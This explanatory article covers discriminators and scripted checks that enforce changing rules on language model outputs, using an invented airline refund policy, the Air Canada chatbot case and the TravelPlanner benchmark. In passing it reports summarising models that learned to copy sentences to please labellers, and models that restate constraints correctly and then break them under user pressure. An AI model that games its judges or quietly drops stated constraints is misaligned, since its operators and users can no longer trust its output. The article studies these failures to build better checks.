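# Human-in-the-loop discriminators for enforcing changing constraints on language model outputs

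## What a discriminator does and where people enter

A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the finished text obeys a rule. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, describe such models as machines for calculating probabilities, with no built-in way to verify whether an output is useful, correct or harmful. Companies that offer a model to customers therefore add checks. One such check is a discriminator, a person or trained model that judges whether, or how probably, an output meets a stated requirement. "Human-in-the-loop" means that people take part while the system is being built and run, for instance by supplying the judgements from which the discriminator learns. Requirements often change, and a discriminator trained on last month's rule will keep enforcing that rule after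 it has been replaced.

The requirement is the constraint, and the language model whose outputs need checking is the generator. Constraints vary a good deal. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists safety, sentiment, consistency of theme and linguistic style among the conditions that developers impose. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, start from a more mundane need: software developers have to constrain a model's output before it will fit into their existing workflows. A length limit, a budget and a ban on certain promises are all constraints. The policy is the written set of rules in force, with its exceptions and conditions. (Papers on reinforcement learning use "policy" for the model under training, which is a different thing.)

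Some constraints, such as a length limit, need no discriminator because a programmer can test them with a scripted check, meaning ordinary code that returns the same verdict every time. That verdict can still be wrong. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) wrote a scripted check for the second line of a rhyming couplet, which had to keep the metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. The check passed 45% of the second lines in the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and they attributed this to the narrowness of the check. It is harder still to write code that decides whether a sentence amounts to a promise, and people build discriminators for questions like that.

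### An airline's refund promises

For example, an airline might forbid its assistant from promising refunds outside the fare rules. If the assistant sends 10,000 replies a day and 2% of them break this rule, that is 200 bad replies a day. The 2% is the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that violate the constraint before any check.

The airline's discriminator scores how likely each reply is to be a violation and flags replies that score above a chosen threshold. At the current threshold, its recall, the share of true violations it flags, is 90%. It catches 180 of the 200 violations, and the other 20 reach customers. Its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags, is 3%, or 294 of 9,800. Lowering the threshold would catch more violations but also raise more false alarms, so the airline cannot improve both rates by moving it. Precision, the share of flagged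 replies that really are violations, is only about 38% because acceptable replies outnumber violations by 49 to 1.

All of these figures depend on knowing which replies actually broke the rule. The reference label is the verdict the builders treat as correct when they train or test a discriminator. For a question like this one, a person usually provides that label.

Air Canada had the same problem in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on its website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied within the 90 days and got no refund, although an Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

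British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

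The sum is trivial for an airline, but the reasoning would apply to every such reply. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence that a language model wrote the answer. The answer was polite and, by any ordinary safety standard, harmless. It was wrong only because of a particular fare rule, and a check would have needed that rule to catch the error. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident because mistaken refund offers lie far outside the fixed categories of harm, such as violence, that most ready-made checks screen for.

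### Four ways a constraint can change

Sometimes a new rule arrives with each request. Suppose the invented airline also serves corporate clients, and each client's booking desk attaches its own instructions, with one firm allowing its travellers cash refunds and another only vouchers. Training on past replies isn't enough to judge a new one, because the rule comes with the request. The discriminator has to receive the rule along with the reply. A rule-reading discriminator does this by taking the policy as text with each case, so people can edit the policy without retraining the model.

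A revision, by contrast, takes effect on a specific date. Suppose the invented airline extends its free-cancellation period from 24 hours to 48 on 1 March. A reply that promises a refund 36 hours after purchase breaks the policy on 28 February but complies with it the next day. The revision also makes some of the airline's labelled examples wrong, and somebody has to find them, or the next round of training will teach the old rule again.

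A change is harder to notice when people start to read the same words differently. The invented airline's policy forbids the assistant to "promise" a refund. For months reviewers allow replies such as "you should get your money back" because they read them as reassurance. Then a customer complains, and the legal department decides that the phrase is a promise. Nobody has edited the policy, so a search for changed documents would not find the shift, which appears only in new human judgements. This kind of drift can happen easily because people disagree about a rule even at a single moment. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, report that their raters did not always agree whether a dialogue agent had broken a rule. They note that raters often lacked knowledge or context and that some requirements were ambiguous.

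Finally, the right verdict may depend on earlier steps. The invented airline's assistant may confirm a refund only after it has looked up the booking and found that the airline cancelled the flight. Under this one policy, "Your refund is on its way" can be correct at the sixth turn and a violation at the second. A discriminator that receives only the latest reply cannot distinguish the two cases, however well it has learned the rule. Hoover and colleagues include violations that span several turns in their test set, and cite these as one reason an older guard model did badly on it.

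### Where people enter

At one minute per reply, a person would need about 167 hours to read one day of the hypothetical airline's output. People cannot check every reply at that volume, so they take part at five specific points.

1. Writing the rule. Someone has to turn "don't give away refunds" into wording that a stranger could apply, exceptions included. Glaese and colleagues used 23 rules for Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue agent, and kept each one short enough to understand without any other context. For the rules on legal, financial and medical advice they consulted an in-house lawyer.

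2. Labelling examples. People read outputs and record whether each one breaks the rule, and their answers become the reference labels. The work can be unpleasant as well as slow: Ji and colleagues note that labelling harmful content for the training of filters often damages the workers' mental health.

3. Choosing which examples matter. Labels cost money, and a thousand routine replies about baggage teach a refund discriminator very little. The people who tested Sparrow went looking for useful cases, steering conversations so that the agent would break one named rule. Wei, Miin and Miin (2024), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Dynamic Constraints through Human-in-the-Loop Discriminators*, give the name "discriminator" to this job, since theirs ranks example travel plans by how much each would help the planner.

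4. Deciding flagged cases. A reviewer at the invented airline can release the 294 acceptable replies that the discriminator stopped and hold back the 180 bad ones. Ji and colleagues describe the usual mixture as automated detection, human moderation and reports from users.

5. Auditing the result. The 20 violations that the discriminator missed are not in the reviewer's queue, so somebody has to sample the replies that passed. Auditors can check labels too. Hoover and colleagues used a language model to label most of their training data, then had three people re-examine 743 of the harder examples. Agreement between the two sets of labels came to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

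If a rule is badly worded, the mistake carries through to every later point where people enter. Labellers, reviewers and auditors who apply the rule faithfully will agree with one another and still be wrong.

### How the idea developed

The term "discriminator" comes from the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In this design, two models train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images of handwritten digits, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real training data. The discriminator is trained to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator is trained to make the discriminator get this wrong. Nobody has to label the samples, because the programmer already knows where each one came from.

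Later work kept the name and the idea that a judge's signal can improve a generator, but changed the question the discriminator answers. In the ideal outcome of adversarial training, the fakes match the real data and the discriminator outputs one half for everything. A discriminator that checks refund promises would be useless if it did the same. It has to stay accurate however good the generator becomes, and its reference labels take work to produce.

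The next step was to attach a classifier to a language model that somebody else had already trained. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, relied on a standard identity of probability:

P(x | a) ∝ P(a | x) · P(x)

Here x is a text and a is an attribute, such as positive sentiment. The language model supplies P(x), the classifier supplies P(a | x), and their product, once rescaled, gives the distribution of texts that have the attribute. Their sentiment classifier had about a thousand parameters, compared with the language model's 345 million. During generation it shifted the model's internal activations without changing its weights. Yang and Klein then trained classifiers to predict, from an unfinished text, whether the finished one would have the attribute, and used the prediction to reweight each next word. This succeeded 44% of the time on the couplet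 task, against 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and zero for the plain model. They acknowledged that the method cannot guarantee compliance. Later work inherited a design from these systems that lets a developer replace the small classifier that encodes the constraint and keep the large model that writes the text.

Reward models came from a different line of research, on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. They then fitted a model r that gives every clip a score, assuming that

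P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

so that a larger gap in score means a more confident prediction. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The agent trained on the predicted scores, and people had to give feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. This made human judgement affordable as a training signal.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. They also found two problems that persist. First, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on some four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25%. Second, a generator trained on human judgements can learn the judges' shortcuts as well as their standards. Their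 summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

People's preferences also don't show whether a reply breaks a rule, since a person can prefer one of two replies that both promise a forbidden refund. Glaese and colleagues dealt with this by training a separate rule reward model to predict whether people would judge a particular rule broken. They combined it with preference models, and people who tried to make the resulting system, Sparrow, break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

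Guard models sit between the generator and the user and judge what passes between them. In *LaMDA* (2022), an early version, a single model served as "both a generator and a discriminator". It wrote and scored several candidate replies, dropped any whose safety score fell below a threshold and ranked the rest for quality. With *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues released a separate model for screening. An in-house team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, of which about three quarters were used for training and the rest for testing. Inan and colleagues objected that the moderation tools then available each enforced only a fixed policy. Llama Guard takes its guidelines as text, so users can put in other categories, although it was trained only on categories of harm. In 2025, Hoover and colleagues extended the approach to arbitrary rules, such as a limit on the number of sentences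 in a reply. People still wrote the first 500 or so rules by hand. Language models helped expand these to 5,000, and people then reviewed them to remove the ambiguous ones.

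## The travel-planning experiment with a human discriminator

Wei and colleagues' October 2024 paper on travel planning has "human-in-the-loop discriminators" in its title, but its human discriminator ranks example plans, while scripts check the outputs. The top-ranked plan goes into the prompt of the language model that does the planning. With the example the human ranked first, the model solved 14 of 180 test requests, compared with 10 for the baseline. Later systems that check constraints while they plan have solved more than 160 of the same 180.

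### The TravelPlanner benchmark

The requests come from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare systems. It contains 1,225 travel requests, each with its own mix of constraints. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives an easy example, a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person within $1,400. Medium requests involve two to eight people and add one requirement to the budget, such as a cuisine or a room that allows pets. Hard requests add three requirements, which may include a ban on flying or driving. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. Everything in a plan must appear in a closed database of about four million records.

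Scripts test each finished plan against up to 13 constraints. Eight are commonsense constraints that the request doesn't state, such as that the traveller shouldn't eat at the same restaurant twice or spend a night without accommodation. The other five, which the benchmark calls hard constraints, come from the request: budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints met, pooled over all plans. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of one kind. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of both kinds.

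Twenty graduate students wrote plans until each request had one that passed all the checks, so every request has at least one known solution. Each plan took 12 minutes on average. Xie and colleagues then reset the budgets based on the cost of the students' plans, since the original budgets might have been too generous.

Language models did very badly at first, with GPT-4 passing 0.6% of requests when it had to look up the flights and hotels itself. *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning* (Miin and Wei, July 2024) was a forerunner of the October study. Both use an easier setting called sole-planning, in which the model receives the relevant records along with the request. Both also refine the prompt on the benchmark's 45 training requests and report results on its 180 validation requests.

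The scripts can't read prose, so GPT-4 Turbo first converts each free-form plan into a structured one, as Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TREK*. A conversion error could therefore cause a good plan to fail or a bad one to pass.

### From evaluation code to prompt

Wei and colleagues wanted to imitate how people learn an unfamiliar task. They argue that people work out the general rules first, then refine them when exceptions turn up. For the general rules, they gave GPT-4o the benchmark's evaluation script and had it summarise the constraints in plain language. They also gave it the inputs and outputs of the script's functions to improve the summary, which became the first generated prompt.

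This only works when a developer can read the code that enforces the constraints. Wei and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a harder case in which the developer sees only inputs and outputs. For example, if a booking system keeps refusing luxury hotels to customers with $1,000 to spend, it presumably has a budget rule. The invented airline's case is harder still, because no code decides whether a reply promises a refund.

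GPT-4 Turbo then planned the trips. With the generated prompt, its plans passed for only 5 of the 180 requests, half as many as with the original TravelPlanner prompt, even though the generated prompt described the checks used to score them. Describing the checks evidently wasn't enough, so Wei and colleagues added a worked example, which they chose using the discriminators.

### How the discriminators ranked examples

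They drew ten plans at random as candidates. The human discriminator is a scoring rule that people wrote for the difficulty of a request:

score = (days − 3)/2 + (cities − 1) + (people − 1) + room rules + cuisines + transport requests

A hypothetical request for five days (1 point), two cities (1), three people (2), one room rule (1), two cuisines (2) and no flights (1) scores 8. The candidate with the highest score becomes the example, on the theory that the planner learns more from a difficult case.

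People chose the features and the weights, and after that a few lines of code could do the ranking. Nobody has to read a plan, because the score is calculated from the request alone. The rule is cruder than the phrase "human expert" suggests. Wei and colleagues assumed equal weights, but longer trips in TravelPlanner also tend to cover more cities, so a long trip counts twice. A party of eight adds seven points, which is more than a seven-day trip through three cities with a ban on flying adds. Budget and room type add nothing, although both are hard constraints.

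The other discriminator was GPT-4o-mini. Wei and colleagues gave it each candidate plan with the evaluation code and told it to favour plans whose features matched checks in the code. It scored each plan from 1 to 100, and they averaged its scores over ten runs. They then added each discriminator's top plan to the generated prompt and ran the planner again. The method allows further rounds until performance reaches a target, but they report only one.

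### The pass rates

The counts and intervals below follow from the published percentages by arithmetic.

| Prompt | Final pass rate | Plans passed, of 180 | 95% interval | Hard-constraint micro rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.55% | 10 | 3.0–9.9% | 50.23% |
| First generated prompt | 2.78% | 5 | 1.2–6.3% | 37.14% |
| With the LLM discriminator's example | 6.11% | 11 | 3.4–10.6% | 14.29% |
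| With the human discriminator's example | 7.78% | 14 | 4.7–12.6% | 24.05% |
| Hand-edited prompt | 12.78% | 23 | 8.7–18.4% | 61.19% |

Wei and colleagues report a 40.2% improvement over the baseline for the human discriminator, a difference of four plans. The Wilson intervals, a standard margin of error for proportions, overlap heavily. A paired test would be fairer because both prompts were tested on the same requests. It would use only the requests that one prompt solved and the other didn't, and check whether they split more unevenly than expected by chance. This requires the result for each request, but the paper gives only totals.

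Given these totals, though, such a test could not find the gain over the baseline significant at the usual 5% level, whichever requests each one solved. The evidence would be strongest if the human discriminator's prompt solved all ten of the requests the baseline solved and four more. Even then, if neither were actually better, all four differences would favor the same side by chance one time in eight, or 12.5% of the time.

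The evidence for the hand-edited prompt is much stronger. Its gain of 13 plans over the baseline would pass the same test whatever the overlap, with a p-value of about 0.035 at worst. The researchers wrote this prompt without a discriminator, by looking at which constraints the baseline kept failing and adding them. Any evidence in the table for keeping people in the loop therefore mostly supports having them read the failures and write better instructions.

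Adding an example to the generated prompt probably also helped. The rise from 5 plans to 14 would pass the test unless the new prompt failed all five requests the old one had solved. It is much less clear whether the choice of example mattered. In July, Miin and Wei picked one by hand from the hardest training plans and got 12. GPT-4o-mini's choice gave 11 and the scoring rule's choice gave 14. These results are too close to distinguish a good ranking from luck, and the table doesn't include the obvious control, an example picked at random.

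Wei and colleagues also converted the travel records from JSON to CSV, a simpler table format, which they say notably improved performance. The baseline still used JSON, so some of the four extra plans may come from the change in format.

### More perfect plans, more violations

The human discriminator's example raised the final pass rate but lowered the share of individual constraints the planner met. The hard-constraint micro rate fell from 37.14% with the first generated prompt to 24.05% with the example. The 180 requests carry 420 hard constraints (one for each of the 60 easy requests, two for each medium one and four for each hard one), so the planner met 101 instead of 156. The commonsense micro rate fell from 81.39% to 70.69%.

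Both changes can happen at once because a plan counts toward the final pass rate only if it meets every commonsense constraint and every hard one. With the generated prompt, 28 plans met every commonsense constraint, but only 5 of those also met every hard constraint. With the human discriminator's example, only 20 plans met every commonsense constraint, but 14 of those also met every hard one. The planner did well on a few requests and worse on the rest.

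Which rate matters depends on how much harm a violation does. A traveller can't use a plan with one fatal mistake, so the final pass rate is reasonable for travel planning. For the invented airline, each forbidden promise costs money however good the other replies are, and by that standard the added example made things worse. The July example, however, raised the hard-constraint micro rate from the same 37.14% to 54.76%. Apparently, either the choice of example can raise or lower this rate a lot, or the rate varies a lot between runs.

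### How well the rankings predicted usefulness

Wei and colleagues also tested the rankings directly. They put each of the ten candidate examples into the prompt, ran the validation requests three times with each, and ordered the candidates by average commonsense pass rate. This required generating 5,400 plans, so a ranking method that required less computation would be useful if it were accurate.

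The paper reports R², the share of the variation in results that the difficulty score accounts for. R² was 0.691 and 0.787 for the micro and macro commonsense rates, 0.753 and 0.199 for the micro and macro hard-constraint rates, and 0.313 for the final pass rate. The paper claims that R² exceeds 0.5 on every metric, but two of the values in its table are lower. With ten plans, R² also has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The results therefore give some evidence that the score predicts commonsense performance, but only weak evidence that it predicts the final pass rate, which is the headline result.

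The only result reported for GPT-4o-mini is that it never ranked the worst candidate first. A random ordering of ten plans would avoid this nine times out of ten.

Wei and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that manual analysis doesn't scale and that they tried only travel planning. A more basic gap for enforcing changing constraints is that they trained no discriminator and no constraint changed during the experiment, although "dynamic constraints" appears in their title. The requests differed from one another, but each stayed fixed once the planner had it, and the evaluation script was the same throughout. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a closer test, FlexTravelBench, which reworks TravelPlanner into 1,185 conversations in which the traveller adds constraints over two or three turns, so the planner has to revise a trip it has already drafted.

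### Later results on TravelPlanner

Wei and colleagues discuss two stronger approaches that were already available in 2024. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan, external checkers look for errors, and the model tries again with their feedback, up to ten times. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists its score as 20.6% on the validation requests.

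In the other approach, by Hao and colleagues, the language model translates the request into formal constraints, and a solver, which is a conventional program, searches for a plan that satisfies all of them. Wei and colleagues object that the dataset behind the method's early results left out details of restaurants and accommodation. On TravelPlanner itself, *TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2026) lists the solver method at 93.3%, while Yuan and colleagues got 85% when they reproduced it. The translation step remains a weak point. When Yuan and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Mistral-7B, a small model, the solver method's score fell to 33.3%.

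Using GPT-4o, TriFlow passes 164 of the 180 requests (91.1%). Rules set the trip's structure, such as the order of the cities and the number of days in each, and the model fills in the details within those limits. Validators check the choices as the plan grows, and no later step may break a constraint that the plan already satisfies. The system can then repair the plan in up to eight rounds. It takes about 23 seconds per request, compared with 246 seconds for the solver method.

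Yuan and colleagues report the highest score in these papers. Their system plans transport, meals, attractions and accommodation separately, then checks the combined plan against shared limits such as the budget. Its plans pass for 94.4% of the requests (170) when it receives the travel records in advance, as Wei and colleagues' planner did, and for 91.7% when it has to look them up. Their comparison table also lists a score of 12.78% for Wei and colleagues. This is the score for the hand-edited prompt, but a reader of the table alone would take it for the discriminator's.

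It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from scripted checks. Chen and colleagues report no run without the validators. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step that tests the parts together, the pass rate fell from 91.7% to 75.6%, a loss of 29 requests. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. Its evaluator is a fixed formula that scores each draft on budget, timing, route, variety and constraints, and sends weak drafts back for revision. The pass rate was 52% for the full system, 30% without the evaluator and 10% for the baseline, so the evaluator accounts for about half of the gain. These figures are rough because the reported baseline ranges from 10% to 25% between tables.

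A newer model doesn't remove the need for such a system. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and looking things up, and it passed 7.2%. The same model passed 61.7% within the paper's own system, where it chooses only among options that already satisfy the constraints and so has little chance to break one. Flash-Lite is a small model, and a larger one might do better unaided. The underlying model clearly matters too, because Yuan and colleagues' system drops to 34.4% with Mistral-7B.

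These gains came from people deciding what to check and writing it down as rules, not from people ranking examples. The scores were also high partly because the benchmark's constraints were public and easy to put into code. A system that totals the cost and looks for repeated restaurants before it submits a plan is running some of the same checks used to grade it.

Qi and colleagues built TREK as a harder test, with 533 solvable trips and 267 impossible ones that the agent should refuse. GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15 agents they tried, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable trips, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 mostly failed on needs that the request implied but didn't state, such as facilities for a disabled traveller. It met these needs in 46.3% of the cases where they applied, and scored at least 86.7% on every other kind of constraint.

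TREK uses a script to check even unstated needs. A table lists the facilities that each of 13 types of traveller requires, and the script looks for them in the records. Such rules still depend on the people who write them. Qi and colleagues originally listed 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, but an audit found thousands of records that suited both types in every pair. Several pairs also reflected stereotypes about age or disability. The team dropped the list and now excludes little beyond plain contradictions, such as a solo traveller in a party of three.

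## Writing the constraint and choosing what checks it

The invented airline's rule is that its assistant may not promise refunds outside the fare rules. An experienced agent would know what this means, but the wording is too vague for a new labeller or a discriminator to apply reliably. Does "you should get your money back" count as a promise? Do today's fare rules apply, or the ones in force when the customer bought the ticket? Labellers who answer these questions differently will produce contradictory labels, so someone has to settle them in writing before labelling starts.

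### One question per rule

gpt-oss-safeguard is a rule-reading discriminator that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* divides a policy into four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples close to the borderline. Writers should avoid "generally" and "usually", state which rule wins when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. The guide recommends 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words, a range that OpenAI attributes to early testing.

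Each criterion should be a single question with a yes-or-no answer. If one rule requires a reply to be accurate, polite and free of refund promises, a failing verdict doesn't show which part failed. The wording also has to leave little room for personal judgment. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) used a language model to make good criteria worse by replacing named quantities and exact values with words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently detailed".

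A criterion should also make sense on its own. *Rubricon* (2026) gives the example of a criterion about "the risk-averse stock", which a grader can't apply until the writer names the company. Phrases like "not listed above" no longer refer to the right items if someone reorders the list.

Splitting a rule doesn't by itself make judges agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five language models the same grading guidelines as running text and as a list of separate criteria. On news summaries, agreement among the models was slightly lower with the list, falling from 0.577 to 0.556 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Splitting mainly helps a builder send each question to whatever answers it best and see which question caused a bad verdict.

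### The refund rule rewritten

This version of the policy is as invented as the airline. It takes effect on 1 March, when the free-cancellation period becomes 48 hours.

*Scope.* The policy covers all replies about refunds for tickets the airline sold, but not those about vouchers or baggage fees. The fare rules in force on the day of the reply apply. A corporate client's instructions take precedence where they are stricter.

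Here, a promise means a statement that the customer will get money back, or should expect to, whether or not it contains the word "refund".

| Question | Evidence needed | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply promise a refund? | The conversation | Discriminator |
| Did the assistant look up the booking before replying? | System log | Script |
| Is the fare refundable, did the airline cancel the flight, or did the customer buy the ticket in the past 48 hours? | Booking record | Script |
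| Does the reply misstate how refunds work? | The reply and the published fare rules | Discriminator |
| Is the customer asking for an exception because of a death or serious illness? | The conversation | Discriminator finds the case, a person decides it |

A reply breaks the policy if it promises a refund without a lookup or without valid grounds, or if it misstates the fare rules. Only a person may grant an exception. The policy then gives borderline examples:

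- "You should get your money back" is a promise.
- "The money will be on your card within five days" is a promise, although it never mentions a refund.
- "You can apply, and the refunds team will decide" is not a promise.
- "I'm sure we can sort this out for you" is unclear. A person decides, and the decision becomes a new example.

The question about misstatements is there because of the Air Canada case. The airline's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about how bereavement claims worked in general, so a check limited to promises about a particular booking might have missed the error.

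Checking for a promise separately from the grounds for it also makes the policy easier to change. Moving from 24 to 48 hours changes one number in a script and doesn't affect the discriminator that detects promises. If the legal department later decides that a new phrase counts as a promise, only the discriminator needs updating, with new examples. There should also be fewer false alarms, because mistaking reassurance for a promise does no harm when the booking qualifies for a refund anyway. But if a customer has two bookings and the system retrieves the wrong one for the script to check, the verdict will be wrong however good the code is.

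### The cost of extra checks

Adding more questions can lead to correct outputs being rejected. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* by having language models grade security reports, some of which contained flaws the researchers had planted. A report had to pass every check. With six hand-written checks, 96% of the correct reports passed, compared with 4% for twelve checks written by a model. Both sets caught every flaw, and changing the judging model moved these rates by only a few percentage points. The model-written checks rejected so many correct reports because they required things outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

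The person who wrote the six checks knew which flaws to expect and the model didn't, so this wasn't a fair comparison between people and models. It does show how much damage an unnecessary requirement can do. Asgari and colleagues found a similar pattern on answers that human annotators had already labelled. Ten generic checks for faithfulness to a source passed 41% of the faithful answers, whereas a single overall verdict passed 81%. The ten checks caught only 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful answers.

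Adding checks increases the number of correct outputs rejected, even if each check is reasonably accurate. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, and their errors are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct outputs pass all ten. At the invented airline, ten independent checks, each with a 3% false-alarm rate, would flag about 2,570 acceptable replies a day, instead of 294 with one check.

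Removing questions that the policy doesn't need is a safer remedy than letting an output fail one check. Allowing one failure raised the share of correct reports that passed another model-written checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%. But for the airline, a reply that failed only the question about grounds would then go out with a forbidden promise in it.

### Script, discriminator or person

A builder should use a scripted check wherever code can compute the property, a discriminator where the answer depends on meaning, and a person where a mistake would have serious consequences or the rule is still ambiguous. A script takes little compute to run, and its author can read exactly what it tests.

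How many constraints a script can check depends on the work. Liu and colleagues collected 134 uses for constraints from professionals at one large technology company in late 2023. About 26% involved a format such as a bulleted list, 24% a choice from fixed options, 16% valid JSON and 16% a length, with some overlap. Code can test all of these. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) could write scripts for 104 of 234 constraints on research proposals, and 14 of those scripts tested only one clause of the constraint. Han and Kim had a model try to match 75 criteria for summaries, conversations and medical advice to four simple scripts, and it matched none. A larger set of scripts might have covered some of them.

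A script can also encode the wrong reading of a rule. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched developers build checks for a model that listed the well-known people and companies mentioned in tweets. All of the developers wanted to keep hashtags out of the list. One meant that "#Nike" should produce no entry, while another would accept "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a script that searched for the "#" character, which was right only for the second developer.

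People come last in this order because their time is scarce, and they aren't the best judges of everything. Some of the developers said they couldn't judge a word count as reliably as a Python function could. They also wanted different tolerances for different criteria, since some failures mattered much more than others. At the invented airline, bereavement requests go to a person because they are rare and sensitive, and mistakes on them are serious.

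### What scripted acceptance can achieve

In September, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) tested scripted acceptance directly in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*. They had commercial models write English reading passages of a set length and difficulty. They measured difficulty as the average of four readability formulas, which estimate a US school grade from features such as sentence length. Each of five difficulty levels corresponded to a range of grades, such as 8 to 10.

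For the baseline, three models each wrote 38 passages from a prompt. The system could prompt a model again if the length was wrong, but it gave no feedback on difficulty. Lengths missed the target by about 7% to 12% on average, but only 21.1% to 31.6% of the passages fell in the right difficulty range. Those outside the range were too easy at the two easiest levels and too hard at the others.

The closed loop started from an existing passage. A script calculated the passage's difficulty and, if it was outside the target range, had the model replace words, restructure sentences or do both, for up to five rounds. The script kept an edit only if it moved the score into the range or closer to its middle and preserved enough of the source's content. Across 240 runs, 92.5% to 98.8% of the passages reached the range, depending on the model, in fewer than two rounds on average. For the two models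 that took part in both tests, the success rate rose from 31.6% to 92.5% and from 21.1% to 98.8%.

The loop probably has an advantage, but these figures are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because revising a passage is a different task from writing one. The hit rates also cover only difficulty, not difficulty and length together.

The content check gave each edit a score:

fidelity = 0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept

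Each term is the share of the source's items that still appear. Accepted texts averaged 0.92 to 0.93, above the usual minimum of 0.72. That minimum is lenient, since a passage could lose four-fifths of its numbers and still reach it if every name and keyword remained. The score also can't detect a changed fact. Zhou and colleagues point out that "increased by 20 percent" could become "decreased by 20 percent" without any penalty. They also acknowledge that the loop optimises the same readability score that defines success, and no reader judged whether the texts were actually easier or harder.

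A script can confirm that the airline's reply is under 120 words and contains the right booking number. But if the model shortens "this fare is not refundable" and drops the "not", both checks still pass, so a discriminator has to read the final wording.

### Models that restate a rule and break it

Kruthof's study is evidence against relying on the generator's own account of whether it complied, though asking for one would be simpler. Seven models each developed proposals from 38 research briefs, which set limits such as a maximum budget or a minimum sample. Over six turns, the user pushed for more novelty, a stronger design and extra components. After each of the first five turns, the study had the model restate the constraints in a copy of the conversation, so its answer never entered the main one.

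The models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy on average. This shows that the constraints were available to the models, though it doesn't test memory, because the brief was still in the conversation. A separate language model then scored the final proposals from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning that every constraint was fully respected. Kruthof's "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of these pressured conversations in which the model restated the constraints correctly but its proposal scored below 4.

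| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

"Violates" is a strong word for most of these cases. With Claude as judge, 91% of them scored 3, meaning a constraint was stretched but not clearly broken. The measured level of adherence also depends heavily on the judge, although it fell under pressure with both judges.

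Three human raters assessed each proposal without knowing the model or the condition. They found at least one outright violation in 2 of 26 proposals written in a single turn (7.7%) and in 15 of 41 written under pressure (36.6%). Across all conditions they found violations in 30 proposals, but the automated judge gave only 5 of these a score that indicated one. Kruthof hid the generator's closing checklist from the raters but not from the judge, and suggests that this may explain part of the gap.

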